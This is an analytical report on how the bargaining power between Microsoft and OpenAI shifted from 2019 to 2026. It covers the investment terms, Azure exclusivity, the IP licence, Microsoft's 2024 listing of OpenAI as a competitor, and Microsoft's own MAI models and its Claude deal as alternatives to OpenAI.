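# How diversification changed the bargaining power between Microsoft and OpenAI

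## What did Microsoft and OpenAI need from each other before 2024?

Microsoft and OpenAI became partners in 2019, and for some years each relied on the other for something it could hardly get anywhere else. Microsoft supplied money and computers, and OpenAI supplied frontier models (AI models among the most capable of their time). Microsoft is an American software company that makes Windows, the Microsoft 365 office programs and the search engine Bing, and runs Azure, a cloud service that rents out computing power in its data centres. OpenAI is a San Francisco company that develops ChatGPT and the GPT series of AI models behind it.

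Between 2024 and 2026 both companies found alternatives to each other, and in April 2026 they dropped the exclusive terms from their contract. This matters for AI safety because few outsiders could press OpenAI on the safety of its releases, and a large partner that can withhold something OpenAI needs is one of them. Whether Microsoft now has more or less of this influence depends partly on how much it had before.

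Much of the evidence for the early years comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose and Microsoft for helping it do so. The claim against Microsoft failed in May 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026), but by then many internal emails and memos had become public. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the documents and cautioned that they were a partial record, which Musk's side had selected to support his case. They are still the best guide to what executives told one another in private.

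### What each side lacked

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and soon wanted more computing than it could pay for. A Microsoft slide deck from August 2016 describes OpenAI's arrangement with Amazon's cloud as $50 million of computing for $10 million in committed funds. Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, negotiated $50 million of computing from Microsoft over three years, and OpenAI moved to Azure. In 2017 OpenAI asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers to train a system that could play the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft cloud executive called the cost a "non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google. Soon afterwards Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (GPUs are the chips that train AI models). His complaint was fair, because OpenAI could take its work to whichever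 cloud made the best offer. Microsoft could also let a prestigious customer go, and neither company would have suffered much.

By mid-2019 both companies were under more pressure. OpenAI had concluded that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computers and staff in the coming years. Microsoft had found out how far behind Google it was. Scott wrote to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that he "got very, very worried" when he looked into the gap. In a memo asking Microsoft's board to approve the investment, disclosed at the trial and described by GeekWire, he warned of "gaps in experience and talent" that would make an in-house programme "time-consuming and risky". Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, still wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. Nadella and Scott in effect overruled him because they thought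 OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than other approaches at the time.

Microsoft also needed a demanding customer. In his memo, Scott wrote of a "frontier AI workload", meaning a customer that would push Azure hard enough to show what kind of data centre Microsoft should build. Google had such a customer in its own researchers. Within six months of the first deal, Microsoft and OpenAI had built a supercomputer together, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

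Microsoft's need for the models themselves grew later, as it began putting them into products. When Microsoft (2023) announced its third investment, it said it would deploy OpenAI's models across its consumer and business products and sell access to them through Azure. Over the following year it built them into Bing, Microsoft 365 and Windows under the name Copilot.

### A nonprofit with investors

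As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shares to sell, so in March 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary to raise money. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) set the multiple at 100 for the first investors and expected lower ones for later rounds. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the nonprofit's mission might conflict.

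Microsoft's money went into this subsidiary in three rounds.

| Date | Sum Microsoft promised | What the public learned at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion, with an option for a second billion | The companies announced the $1 billion |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion | Nothing until January 2023 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | A "multiyear, multibillion dollar" investment, with no exact figure |

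In a quarterly filing in autumn 2024, Microsoft reported "total funding commitments of $13 billion" to OpenAI, a phrase quoted in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission. Most accounts of the partnership describe this total as money that Microsoft "invested", but commitments can include money not yet paid. OpenAI had therefore received at most $13 billion by January 2023, and probably far less, because the largest commitment was only days old and ran over several years.

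Two people familiar with the 2023 deal told Fortune (2023) that much of its value would come as computing on Azure rather than cash. The FTC's staff found the same pattern in Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. They called it "circular spending", in which the cloud company invests and the developer spends a large part of the investment on that company's cloud. This lowers the investor's risk. It also makes it harder for the developer to leave, because Azure credits can't be used on Amazon's cloud.

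### What Microsoft got in return

The 2019 agreement made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and the 2023 agreement confirmed this. Under Azure exclusivity, OpenAI had to run all its research, products and API on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. The API is the interface through which outside developers and companies pay to use a model in their own software. OpenAI also had to buy a series of supercomputers that Microsoft agreed to build for it.

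The IP licence gave Microsoft the right to use OpenAI's models and other technology in its own products. The licence was exclusive, so OpenAI could still use its inventions but could not grant the same rights to anyone else. It did not cover artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work, which OpenAI kept for itself. These terms were better for Microsoft than those of 2019, when Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". OpenAI's position had also improved, because only Microsoft could sell what came out of the partnership under the first agreement, and by 2023 both companies could.

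Microsoft and OpenAI each paid the other a revenue share, which is a percentage of sales, because both made money from OpenAI's technology. OpenAI paid Microsoft roughly 20%, according to press reports summarised in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Because the payment depended on sales, Microsoft collected it whether or not OpenAI made a profit.

Microsoft was separately entitled to nearly half of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment, and could then keep earning up to a cap. In a January 2023 memo to the board, reported in GeekWire's coverage of Nadella's testimony, Microsoft's president Brad Smith projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion investment. That is about seven times the investment, far below the 100 times open to the first investors. However, a footnote provided for an increase of 20% a year from 2025, which would roughly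 double the sum after four increases. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, had doubted as early as 2019 that the cap would constrain anyone, and expected the main gains to come from Azure in any case.

### Leverage, influence and control

If a café buys all its bread from one bakery and an equally good bakery opens across the road, the café can ask for a lower price and has a fair chance of getting it. If the nearest alternative is an hour's drive away, the café will probably pay what the bakery asks, unless the bakery needs the café's business to survive. The café's *outside option* is what it could still get if the arrangement ended, after accounting for the drive. Its *bargaining leverage* is its ability to get the terms it wants because the bakery would lose more than the café would if the deal broke down. A poor outside option does not always mean weak leverage, since the other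 side's option may be worse.

Discussions of Microsoft and OpenAI often confuse three kinds of power: leverage over price and terms, influence over the other company's decisions, and legal control, which is the right to make those decisions. A café owner, for example, can have a great deal of leverage over the price of bread without choosing the bakery's staff or deciding when it opens.

OpenAI's nonprofit board held legal control, and Microsoft had no seat on it. The 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed Microsoft to appoint a director, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement left out that right. Microsoft could veto a short list of "Major Decisions", including changes to OpenAI's corporate structure, mergers and distributions to partners, but it had no say over which models OpenAI trained or when it released them. The veto came from a requirement that investors who had contributed a majority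 of the capital approve these decisions. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the capital after the first deal and 98% at a later point. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company never rejected a request.

The fullest study of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI is *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had moved from "material influence", the ability to affect a company's policy, to "de facto control", the ability to determine it. Microsoft conceded that it had held material influence since 2019. After reading internal documents from both companies, the CMA concluded that this influence was strong but fell short of control.

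Some concrete evidence suggests that Microsoft influenced OpenAI's decisions. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI raised with Microsoft a proposed collaboration with a software maker whose product competed with one of Microsoft's, and the collaboration did not go ahead. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that in 2022 Altman described a revenue target of $100 million as a condition of Microsoft's next investment, and OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response. But in August 2023 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for businesses that competed directly for Microsoft's customers, which a company under Microsoft's control probably would not have done.

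The two companies' statements to the CMA deserve some suspicion, especially OpenAI's. OpenAI first denied that Microsoft had even material influence over it. In September 2024, when it was seeking looser terms, it described Microsoft's hold over "five critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used it. The CMA redacted most of the detail. The legible examples concern partners, customers and computing capacity, as one would expect in a competition case, and none concerns testing a model or deciding to release one. On that subject there is only OpenAI's own statement that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products.

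### Where each could have gone in January 2023

OpenAI's obvious alternatives for computing were Amazon and Google, and it had used both. But the new contract ran until 2030, so OpenAI could move only with Microsoft's consent or by breaking the agreement. Moving would also have been slow. After the 2019 deal, OpenAI had to adapt its services to Azure, and the FTC's staff inferred from changes in its public code that the work was still going on 17 months later. By 2023, moving would have meant giving up supercomputers that Microsoft had designed around OpenAI's models. Amazon was the more natural host because Google was the competitor that both Microsoft and OpenAI had been trying to catch, but Amazon might not have had enough chips to spare. By late 2023, developers were reporting waits of several months for AI chips on the major clouds.

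Few other investors could provide as much money as OpenAI needed. It had raised funds from the venture firm Khosla Ventures and from the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, but those contributions were tiny next to Microsoft's 98% of the capital. Nadella testified that Microsoft had backed a laboratory nobody else was willing to fund. He was speaking for a defendant, but Microsoft's share of the capital supports his claim. OpenAI still had little to reassure a cautious lender at the start of 2023, when, according to Fortune (2023), it had minimal revenue and a few hundred employees.

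OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it reached 100 million users within two months. Investors who had ignored OpenAI that summer might well have competed for a stake by the following spring. But ChatGPT's success probably came too late to do much for the terms OpenAI got from Microsoft in January 2023, because the companies had been negotiating since the summer.

Microsoft's alternatives to OpenAI were to buy models from another developer or build its own. Google, the developer it most feared, competed with it in search, cloud computing and office software, and in January 2023 Fortune was still asking when Google would begin selling its most advanced AI. Microsoft had its own models, including a family called Turing, but Nadella had already decided that the company could not afford two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself, and had diverted scarce computing away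 from his own AI teams. He called the investment in OpenAI a "one-way door" and told the court that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". In an April 2022 email, he worried that Microsoft might end up like IBM, which had helped Microsoft, then a small partner, become the more important company.

The IP licence softened this dependence. In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman, Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation", along with the people, the computers and the data. He had customers and shareholders to reassure that week, and the claim is hard to reconcile with his later testimony. The licence did mean that Microsoft would not have lost its existing products overnight, but keeping up with the frontier afterwards would have required heavy spending. Microsoft calculated that taking on OpenAI's staff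 would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice what it had committed to OpenAI since 2019.

At the start of 2023, Microsoft was in a much stronger position on computing. Altman told Nadella that winter that ChatGPT had reached its capacity at 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people. Under the contract, only Microsoft could supply more computing. Microsoft was also stronger on money, though that advantage was shrinking as ChatGPT grew, and it could veto any change to OpenAI's structure. OpenAI was stronger on models, because it chose what to build and Microsoft had no comparable supplier.

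OpenAI also made its own decisions about releases, and within OpenAI those decisions were largely made by management. Two members of the nonprofit board, which had legal control, testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on social media. Microsoft could have threatened to slow the supply of computers over a release it thought unsafe, but that would have held back the models its own products were about to depend on.

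## What did it mean that Microsoft named OpenAI a competitor in 2024?

On July 30, 2024, Microsoft listed OpenAI as a competitor in its 10-K, the annual report that a US listed company files with the securities regulator. It had never done so before, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Microsoft Adds OpenAI to Its List of Competitors in AI and Search*. The label drew attention because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and exclusive cloud provider. But the two companies had been selling to the same customers for at least a year, and the label did not change their contract. A year later, Microsoft removed the names of all its competitors, including OpenAI.

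### What Microsoft wrote

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2024), which covers the year to June 2024, names OpenAI as a competitor in two places. In the section on Azure, Microsoft wrote that its AI offerings compete with those from Amazon, Google, and "other emerging competitors, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, and other open source offerings". It added that many of these competitors "are also current or potential partners". It also listed OpenAI, immediately after Google, among the rivals to its search and advertising business.

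The filing that named OpenAI a competitor also described it as a long-term partner whose models Microsoft used across its products. OpenAI was therefore a supplier as well as a rival. It was also a customer, since Microsoft wrote, "As OpenAI’s exclusive cloud provider, Azure powers all of OpenAI's workloads."

Microsoft has also named other partners as competitors. It used almost the same phrase, "current or potential partners and customers", for the computer makers that compete with its Surface laptops. Dell, for example, sells PCs with Windows installed, so Microsoft earns money from Dell's sales while trying to win some of Dell's customers. People don't generally take this as a sign that the two companies are about to end their partnership.

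### Where the companies competed

By mid-2024, a business that wanted OpenAI's models could buy access from OpenAI directly or through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. A CNBC report carried by NBC New York noted that people looking for a chatbot could use ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot. Both companies also wanted to sell AI to large organisations for tasks such as software development and customer service, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Places OpenAI on List of AI/Search Rivals*. Microsoft was partly protected when it lost one of these sales to OpenAI, because it received a share of OpenAI's revenue and rented computers to OpenAI.

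Competition in search was newer. OpenAI had announced a prototype search engine, SearchGPT, only the week before Microsoft filed its report. heise's *Microsoft now sees OpenAI as a competitor in AI and internet search* noted that only testers could use it at first, so it can hardly have taken any advertising from Bing by then. Microsoft was also testing a feature that used AI to summarise Bing's search results. In search, Microsoft was naming a competitor it expected to face. The announcement probably prompted Microsoft to list OpenAI as a search competitor, though Microsoft may have known about the product before the public did.

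Competition in search could also complicate safety discussions between the two companies. If Microsoft had asked OpenAI to delay SearchGPT for more testing, OpenAI could reasonably have wondered whether Microsoft was trying to protect users or Bing.

OpenAI played down the news. A spokesperson told CNBC that the relationship had not changed, that the companies had formed the partnership understanding that they would compete, and that Microsoft remained a good partner. Lee and Chen report in *Partners turned rivals* that Microsoft made no further comment. Nadella had recently told the New York Times that he loved how Altman called him every day to say "I need more", presumably meaning computing power.

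OpenAI's claim that the two companies had always expected to compete is believable, since the 2023 agreement let both sell OpenAI's technology. Its assurance that all was well deserves less trust, because less than two months later OpenAI was seeking looser terms and telling the CMA how strong Microsoft's hold over it was.

### What a competitor list is for

US securities rules require a listed company to describe its business so that investors can judge what its shares are worth. The rule, Item 101(c) of Regulation S-K, used to list specific items for companies to cover. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) replaced this with a more flexible approach and a list of suggested topics, as the National Law Review explains. One topic is "competitive conditions", which a company should discuss if they are material, meaning important enough to affect an investor's decision.

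Companies differ over whether to name their rivals. Apple, Meta and Nvidia do, but Amazon has not since 1999, Tesla last did in 2020, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, stopped after 2022, according to *Microsoft ends tradition of naming competitors in regulatory filings* (2025), a CNBC report republished by Newsio. Microsoft therefore had a good deal of choice about whether to name OpenAI.

A company also has a defensive reason to name a rival early. If OpenAI later took a large part of Microsoft's business, shareholders would find it harder to argue that Microsoft had hidden the danger from them. This might explain why Microsoft mentioned a week-old prototype.

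Microsoft's Azure exclusivity, IP licence and revenue share did not change when it named OpenAI a competitor, because they came from an agreement that both companies had signed and Microsoft wrote its annual report alone.

### How the wording changed from 2023 to 2026

According to Shibu in *OpenAI's Biggest Investor Is Now Listed as a Rival*, Microsoft's 2022 report mentioned OpenAI only once, in connection with the Azure OpenAI Service. The table compares the business sections of the next four reports, each covering the year to June.

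| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals to Microsoft's AI offerings | Products from Amazon, Google and Meta; open-source models | Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta; open-source models | Large cloud companies, "emerging competitors" and open-source models, with no names |
| Rivals in search advertising | Google, Meta and various websites | Google, OpenAI, Meta and various websites | Search engines, social platforms and websites, with no names |
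| OpenAI as a partner | Long-term partner, with Azure as its exclusive cloud | The same | No mention |
| Dependence on any single licence or agreement | Not material | Not material | Not material |

Microsoft's *Annual Report* (2023) already described many AI rivals as "current or potential partners", so Microsoft did not invent that wording to make naming OpenAI a competitor seem less hostile. OpenAI was also one of nine companies on the 2024 competitor list but not the 2023 one. The others included Anthropic, the data company Databricks, the security company CrowdStrike and Workday, which makes software for managing staff and finances. Microsoft seems to have been updating the whole list.

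A less prominent change in 2024 may be better evidence of Microsoft's plans than its naming of OpenAI as a competitor. In 2023, Microsoft cited OpenAI's GPT-4 as its example of the advanced models that ran on Azure. In the same place a year later, it wrote that customers could use "a variety of large language models". It also described a new internal group, Microsoft AI, whose work included "developing advanced AI models". By then, Microsoft was presenting Azure as a place to get models from many suppliers, including Microsoft itself.

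Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2025) no longer names any competitors in its business section. CNBC counted more than 25 in the previous year's report and found that Microsoft had been naming rivals since at least 1994. Apple and IBM, which had competed with Microsoft for decades, were dropped at the same time as OpenAI, so we can't infer from the deletion whether Microsoft had come to see OpenAI as less of a rival.

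Microsoft also removed the paragraph about its partnership with OpenAI, probably to shorten the document rather than because relations had cooled. The paragraph had been part of a long description of Microsoft's products and ambitions, which Microsoft cut to three bullet points. The whole business section shrank from 19 pages in 2023 to 13 in 2025 and 11 in 2026. Part of the paragraph was also out of date, because in January 2025 Microsoft had exchanged exclusivity over new computing capacity for a right of first refusal, meaning a right to supply the capacity before OpenAI could buy it elsewhere. But Microsoft could have corrected that part without deleting the whole paragraph.

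In 2025, Microsoft still named Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Lenovo as companies that distribute its software, and dropped them only the following year, so it could have kept a line about OpenAI if it had wanted one. However, Microsoft's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), a version for shareholders, still acknowledged the partnership. It lists OpenAI first among partners whose models customers could use on Azure, ahead of Cohere, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and xAI.

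Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) was its first annual report after the exclusive terms ended in April 2026. Its business section names no competitors and does not name OpenAI as a partner either. The previous year's report followed the same pattern, so these omissions are weak evidence about the new contract.

### Why Microsoft added the name

Some commentators thought Microsoft was trying to appear more independent of OpenAI to competition regulators. The timing makes this plausible. Fortune (2024) reported that authorities in the US, the European Union and the UK were all looking at the partnership or at Microsoft's wider position in AI. Earlier that month, Microsoft had also given up its non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board. McKay, in *Microsoft Lists OpenAI as Competitor*, called the label "more about regulatory strategy than a fundamental shift" in the relationship. GZERO Media's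 *Are Microsoft and OpenAI friends or foes?* accepted that SearchGPT could compete with Bing but gave more weight to the investigations.

If Microsoft's lawyers wanted to calm regulators, calling OpenAI a competitor would have been of little use. The CMA wanted to know whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI, and a company can control a competitor just as it can control a supplier. The label might even have added to regulators' concerns, since they tend to worry more when a company has a large stake in a rival than when it has one in a business it doesn't compete with. A company with a large stake in a rival may have less reason to compete hard.

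Microsoft's report exists to inform investors, so naming OpenAI was, in a weak sense, a message to them. But Microsoft probably didn't want to emphasize it, since it only added one name to two long lists and then declined to elaborate. Investors were uneasy about how much Microsoft was spending on AI, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's immense success in AI and new "temporary prototype" search tool*. Listing OpenAI as a rival could have reminded them that Microsoft had its own AI business, or warned them that OpenAI might take some of that business away.

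The most convincing explanation is that Microsoft was making a routine update to its list of competitors, and OpenAI now belonged on it. The companies' products overlapped, OpenAI agreed that they were competing, and Microsoft added eight other names at the same time. This doesn't fully explain why Microsoft waited until 2024, since ChatGPT and Microsoft's own chatbot were already competing for users in mid-2023. The delay may be partly because OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for businesses in August 2023, just after Microsoft had finished that year's report. The regulators' interest may also have made Microsoft more willing to name OpenAI, but neither the filing nor either company's comments confirm this.

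Microsoft's naming of OpenAI as a competitor is good evidence that by mid-2024 it saw OpenAI as a commercial rival and thought its shareholders should know. The naming gave both companies a reason to look for alternatives, since neither would want to rely too heavily on a competitor. But we can infer very little from it about bargaining leverage, which depends on what each company could get elsewhere. After the filing, OpenAI still could not move its computing without Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft was still using OpenAI's models across its products.

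### "Not materially dependent"

One sentence in Microsoft's 2024 report seems to bear more directly on leverage. The company said it believed that its research and product development were "not materially dependent on any single license or other agreement with a third party". Yet Nadella testified to "a massive dependency" on OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with that statement.

They are easier to reconcile if the sentence in the filing has a narrow meaning. It comes at the end of a passage on intellectual property, just after Microsoft says that it can generally obtain the licences it needs on reasonable terms. It concerns Microsoft's ability to keep developing products, and many of its products, from Windows to Xbox games, would survive without OpenAI. "Materially" is a high threshold for a company with $245 billion in annual revenue, and the IP licence made a sudden loss of access unlikely.

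The sentence is defensible as a statement about the whole company, but it would be misleading as a description of Microsoft's AI products in 2023 or 2024. Copilot was central to what Microsoft was building, and it relied on models that Microsoft obtained through its agreement with OpenAI.

The sentence is a poor guide to how dependent Microsoft was, because it hardly ever changes. Microsoft used it in 2023, when it had no comparable supplier of frontier models, and again in 2026, when it had found alternatives. The only difference across those four reports is a hyphen added to "third party". A better test is which models Microsoft puts in its products, and what it could use instead if OpenAI's were no longer available.

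## How far can Microsoft now do without OpenAI's models?

By the end of 2026, Microsoft could use models it had trained itself instead of OpenAI's for many everyday office tasks and much routine coding. For harder work, it could buy access to Anthropic's Claude models. Microsoft still used OpenAI's models for some of its hardest problems and had little reason to stop, because its licence to use them runs to 2032.

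Microsoft gained these alternatives partly by buying models from several suppliers and partly by building its own laboratory.

### Hiring a laboratory

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, to run its new Microsoft AI division. Most of the staff of Inflection, the start-up he led, came with him. According to press reports, Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. Altman's dismissal four months earlier had probably made Microsoft keener to have its own team.

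Inflection made a chatbot called Pi, so its staff knew how to build a model for consumer chat. Earlier that month, Inflection had said that its newest model reached about 94% of GPT-4's average performance and took 40% as much computing power to train. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in 2022, and Microsoft kept using OpenAI's models in Copilot. Microsoft now had people who could build an alternative, but they would need more than a year to produce one.

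In August 2025, Microsoft AI released MAI-1-preview, a text model trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Microsoft said the model could help power future versions of Copilot, according to Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*. CNBC reported that it ranked 13th for text on LMArena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. OpenAI's models ranked higher. MAI-1-preview might have handled simple questions in Microsoft's consumer chatbot, but it could not replace OpenAI's best models in coding or difficult reasoning.

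### Buying from Anthropic

Anthropic offered a faster way to get a frontier model. In September 2025 Microsoft added Claude to Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. Customers could choose it in Researcher, a tool for long research tasks, and in Copilot Studio, where companies build AI agents. OpenAI's models stayed in place, and IntuitionLabs, a software consultancy, quotes Microsoft's assurance that Copilot would "continue to be powered by OpenAI's latest models".

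Claude can replace OpenAI's models in more kinds of work than Microsoft's own models can, including coding and the hardest reasoning. Microsoft's behaviour is good evidence of this. It offers Claude next to OpenAI's models in GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, for work that needs a frontier model, and it judges its own models against Claude. Its engineers also liked Claude Code, Anthropic's rival coding tool. Semafor reported in 2026 that Microsoft had told staff in some divisions they would lose access to it, which annoyed some of them. The reported reasons were partly the cost and partly that Microsoft wanted staff to use and improve GitHub Copilot.

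In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing on Azure. The spending was circular, as in Microsoft's early deals with OpenAI, because Microsoft was funding a customer of its own cloud. Before the deal, Claude ran on Amazon's cloud even when people used it in Copilot. Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion paper gain on the stake for the quarter to June 2026.

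The Stack, a technology news site, warned that Microsoft might be replacing a difficult dependence on OpenAI with a similar one on Anthropic. In some ways the new dependence would be worse. Microsoft's licence lets it use OpenAI's models until 2032, but it has announced no comparable right to Claude. Anthropic also competes with Microsoft for programmers as customers, and it needs Microsoft much less than OpenAI did in 2019 because Amazon and Google both invest in it and supply it with cloud computing.

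Microsoft would therefore gain little by dropping OpenAI for Anthropic. It gains more by using both, because it can move work to one if the other raises its price or falls behind.

### Microsoft's own models at work

Microsoft AI announced seven models in June 2026 at Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference. An October 2025 change to Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had allowed it to pursue AGI on its own. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) described the aim as "long term self-sufficiency" and wrote that Microsoft does not use distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of another developer's model. A laboratory that keeps up by distilling OpenAI's models still depends on OpenAI to supply them.

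The most ambitious of the seven was MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. According to Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), it scored 97% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software. The SWE-Bench Pro score put it level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Suleyman's main comparisons at the launch were with Anthropic's models rather than OpenAI's.

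Microsoft's model did less well in other comparisons. *Microsoft MAI vs Claude* (Pritchard, 2026) found Opus 4.6 ahead on three other tests, which cover graduate-level science, command-line work and a different set of software problems. The Decoder (2026) put Microsoft's model roughly level with V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) noted that Microsoft's model was available only in private preview at first. Suleyman told Semafor that Microsoft had caught up with the state of the art of "just a few months ago". In June 2026, Microsoft still needed OpenAI or Anthropic for the hardest reasoning.

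Microsoft has a much better case for replacing OpenAI's models in everyday work, because it has put its own smaller models into products that millions of people use. The table lists Microsoft's comparisons with particular OpenAI models, taken from the Build launch, Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel*, Suleyman's *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* (2026) and Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026).

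| Date | Microsoft's model | OpenAI's model | Result for Microsoft's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | MAI model tuned for Excel | GPT-5.4 | Comparable quality, up to 10 times more efficient |
| June 2026 | MAI model tuned for the consultancy McKinsey | GPT-5.5 | Better quality on McKinsey's tasks at a tenth of the cost |
| July 2026 | MAI-Code-1-Flash, for coding | GPT-5.4 Mini | Developers accepted its code at a rate about 10% higher |
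| July 2026 | MAI model in use in Excel | GPT-5.6 | On par for the most common tasks |
| July 2026 | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash in PowerPoint | GPT-Image-2 | Up to 84% lower GPU costs |
| November 2026 | MAI Code 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% of the coding quality at about 40% of the price |
| November 2026 | MAI Code 2 Flash | GPT-6 Luna | Equal performance at 65% of the price |
| November 2026 | MAI Cyber 2 Flash, for security | GPT-6 Astra | Better quality on one security test at under 2% of the cost per task |

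In Excel, Microsoft does this with MAI-Code-1-Flash, a model with only 5 billion active parameters (the numbers it uses to process each piece of text), which Microsoft trained further on spreadsheet tasks. OpenAI's general models can do many things that Excel users never ask for, and Microsoft saves money by leaving those out. The July comparison used feedback from people working in Excel, which is better evidence about office work than results from a mathematics competition. But it covered "the most common tasks", and a company that builds complicated financial models may care more about the uncommon ones.

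Microsoft has made less progress in Copilot Chat, Outlook and parts of PowerPoint, where Microsoft AI said it was still extending this approach.

In coding, Microsoft moved quickly from competing with OpenAI's small models to coming close to its large ones. The July comparison was with GPT-5.4 Mini, a cheap model for quick jobs. By November, MAI Code 2 was within 2% of GPT-6.1 Sol, a difference a programmer might not notice on most days, though OpenAI had by then moved on to GPT-6.2.

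The tenfold cost saving for Excel is a projection from OpenAI's public prices, according to a footnote from Microsoft AI. Outside customers pay those prices, but Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own computers under the licence, so its saving depends more on how many chips each model needs, and on which chips. The Excel model runs on Nvidia's older A100 and H100 chips, which leaves the newest ones free for other work.

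Microsoft's security software shows most clearly how the company divides work between its own models and OpenAI's. Its MDASH system uses many AI agents to look for flaws in code. Suleyman wrote that Microsoft designed the system so that its own model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, could handle up to 90% of tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 handled the exceptionally hard 10%. In July the system scored 12 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Mythos on a security test called CyberGym, at half the cost. Nadella credited the result to Microsoft's model combined with its own software when he spoke to investors, but the system also used OpenAI's model.

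Consumer chat has the least direct evidence. Microsoft made its own image model the default in Bing Image Creator, and raters in blind comparisons preferred Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. These results suggest that Microsoft could run a decent chatbot without OpenAI, but not that it could win over ChatGPT's users, who have stayed even though Microsoft offers them a chatbot built on OpenAI's models.

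### Did Microsoft train a better model than OpenAI's?

On October 15, 2026, Microsoft announced that it had finished the first stage of training MAI-Base-2, a much larger model. Suleyman told staff the same day that it was better than the model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the computing power.

The comparison was between base models. A base model is the result of pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from very large amounts of data. Developers then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Ehsan (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* that MAI-Base-2 was still in post-training and had no release date. Microsoft had trained it for 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, but in October it could not yet replace anything in Copilot.

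Suleyman was unusually well placed for a competitor to make the comparison. Microsoft had tested the models privately, using technical information it held about OpenAI's, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). But he was also speaking to his own staff, whom he presumably wanted to encourage.

In November Suleyman made a more modest claim in public. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories report their base models' log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). Suleyman replied that MAI-Base-2 scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test, "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*. Both statements could be true, since the October tests may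 have used different text. But if Microsoft had a clear lead on OpenAI's test, Suleyman would probably have said so.

Microsoft's newest base model is well ahead of GPT-4, the model that Copilot relied on in 2023. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and even Microsoft's previous base model scored better, at 0.878. But OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8, and one scores about 0.76. To reach that score, Microsoft would have to improve as much again as it did between its last two base models, and such gains usually get more expensive.

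MAI-Base-2 is the best sign so far that Microsoft could eventually replace OpenAI's models for the hardest reasoning tasks. Microsoft trained it within a year of the contract change that Suleyman said had "set free" the company to pursue its own frontier models. If post-training goes well, Microsoft should have a model close to one that OpenAI was selling in the summer of 2026.

### How much work has moved away from OpenAI

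There appears to be no published figure for the share of Copilot use, or of AI use on Azure, that goes to models from companies other than OpenAI. Microsoft publishes many related numbers, several of which are easy to mistake for this one.

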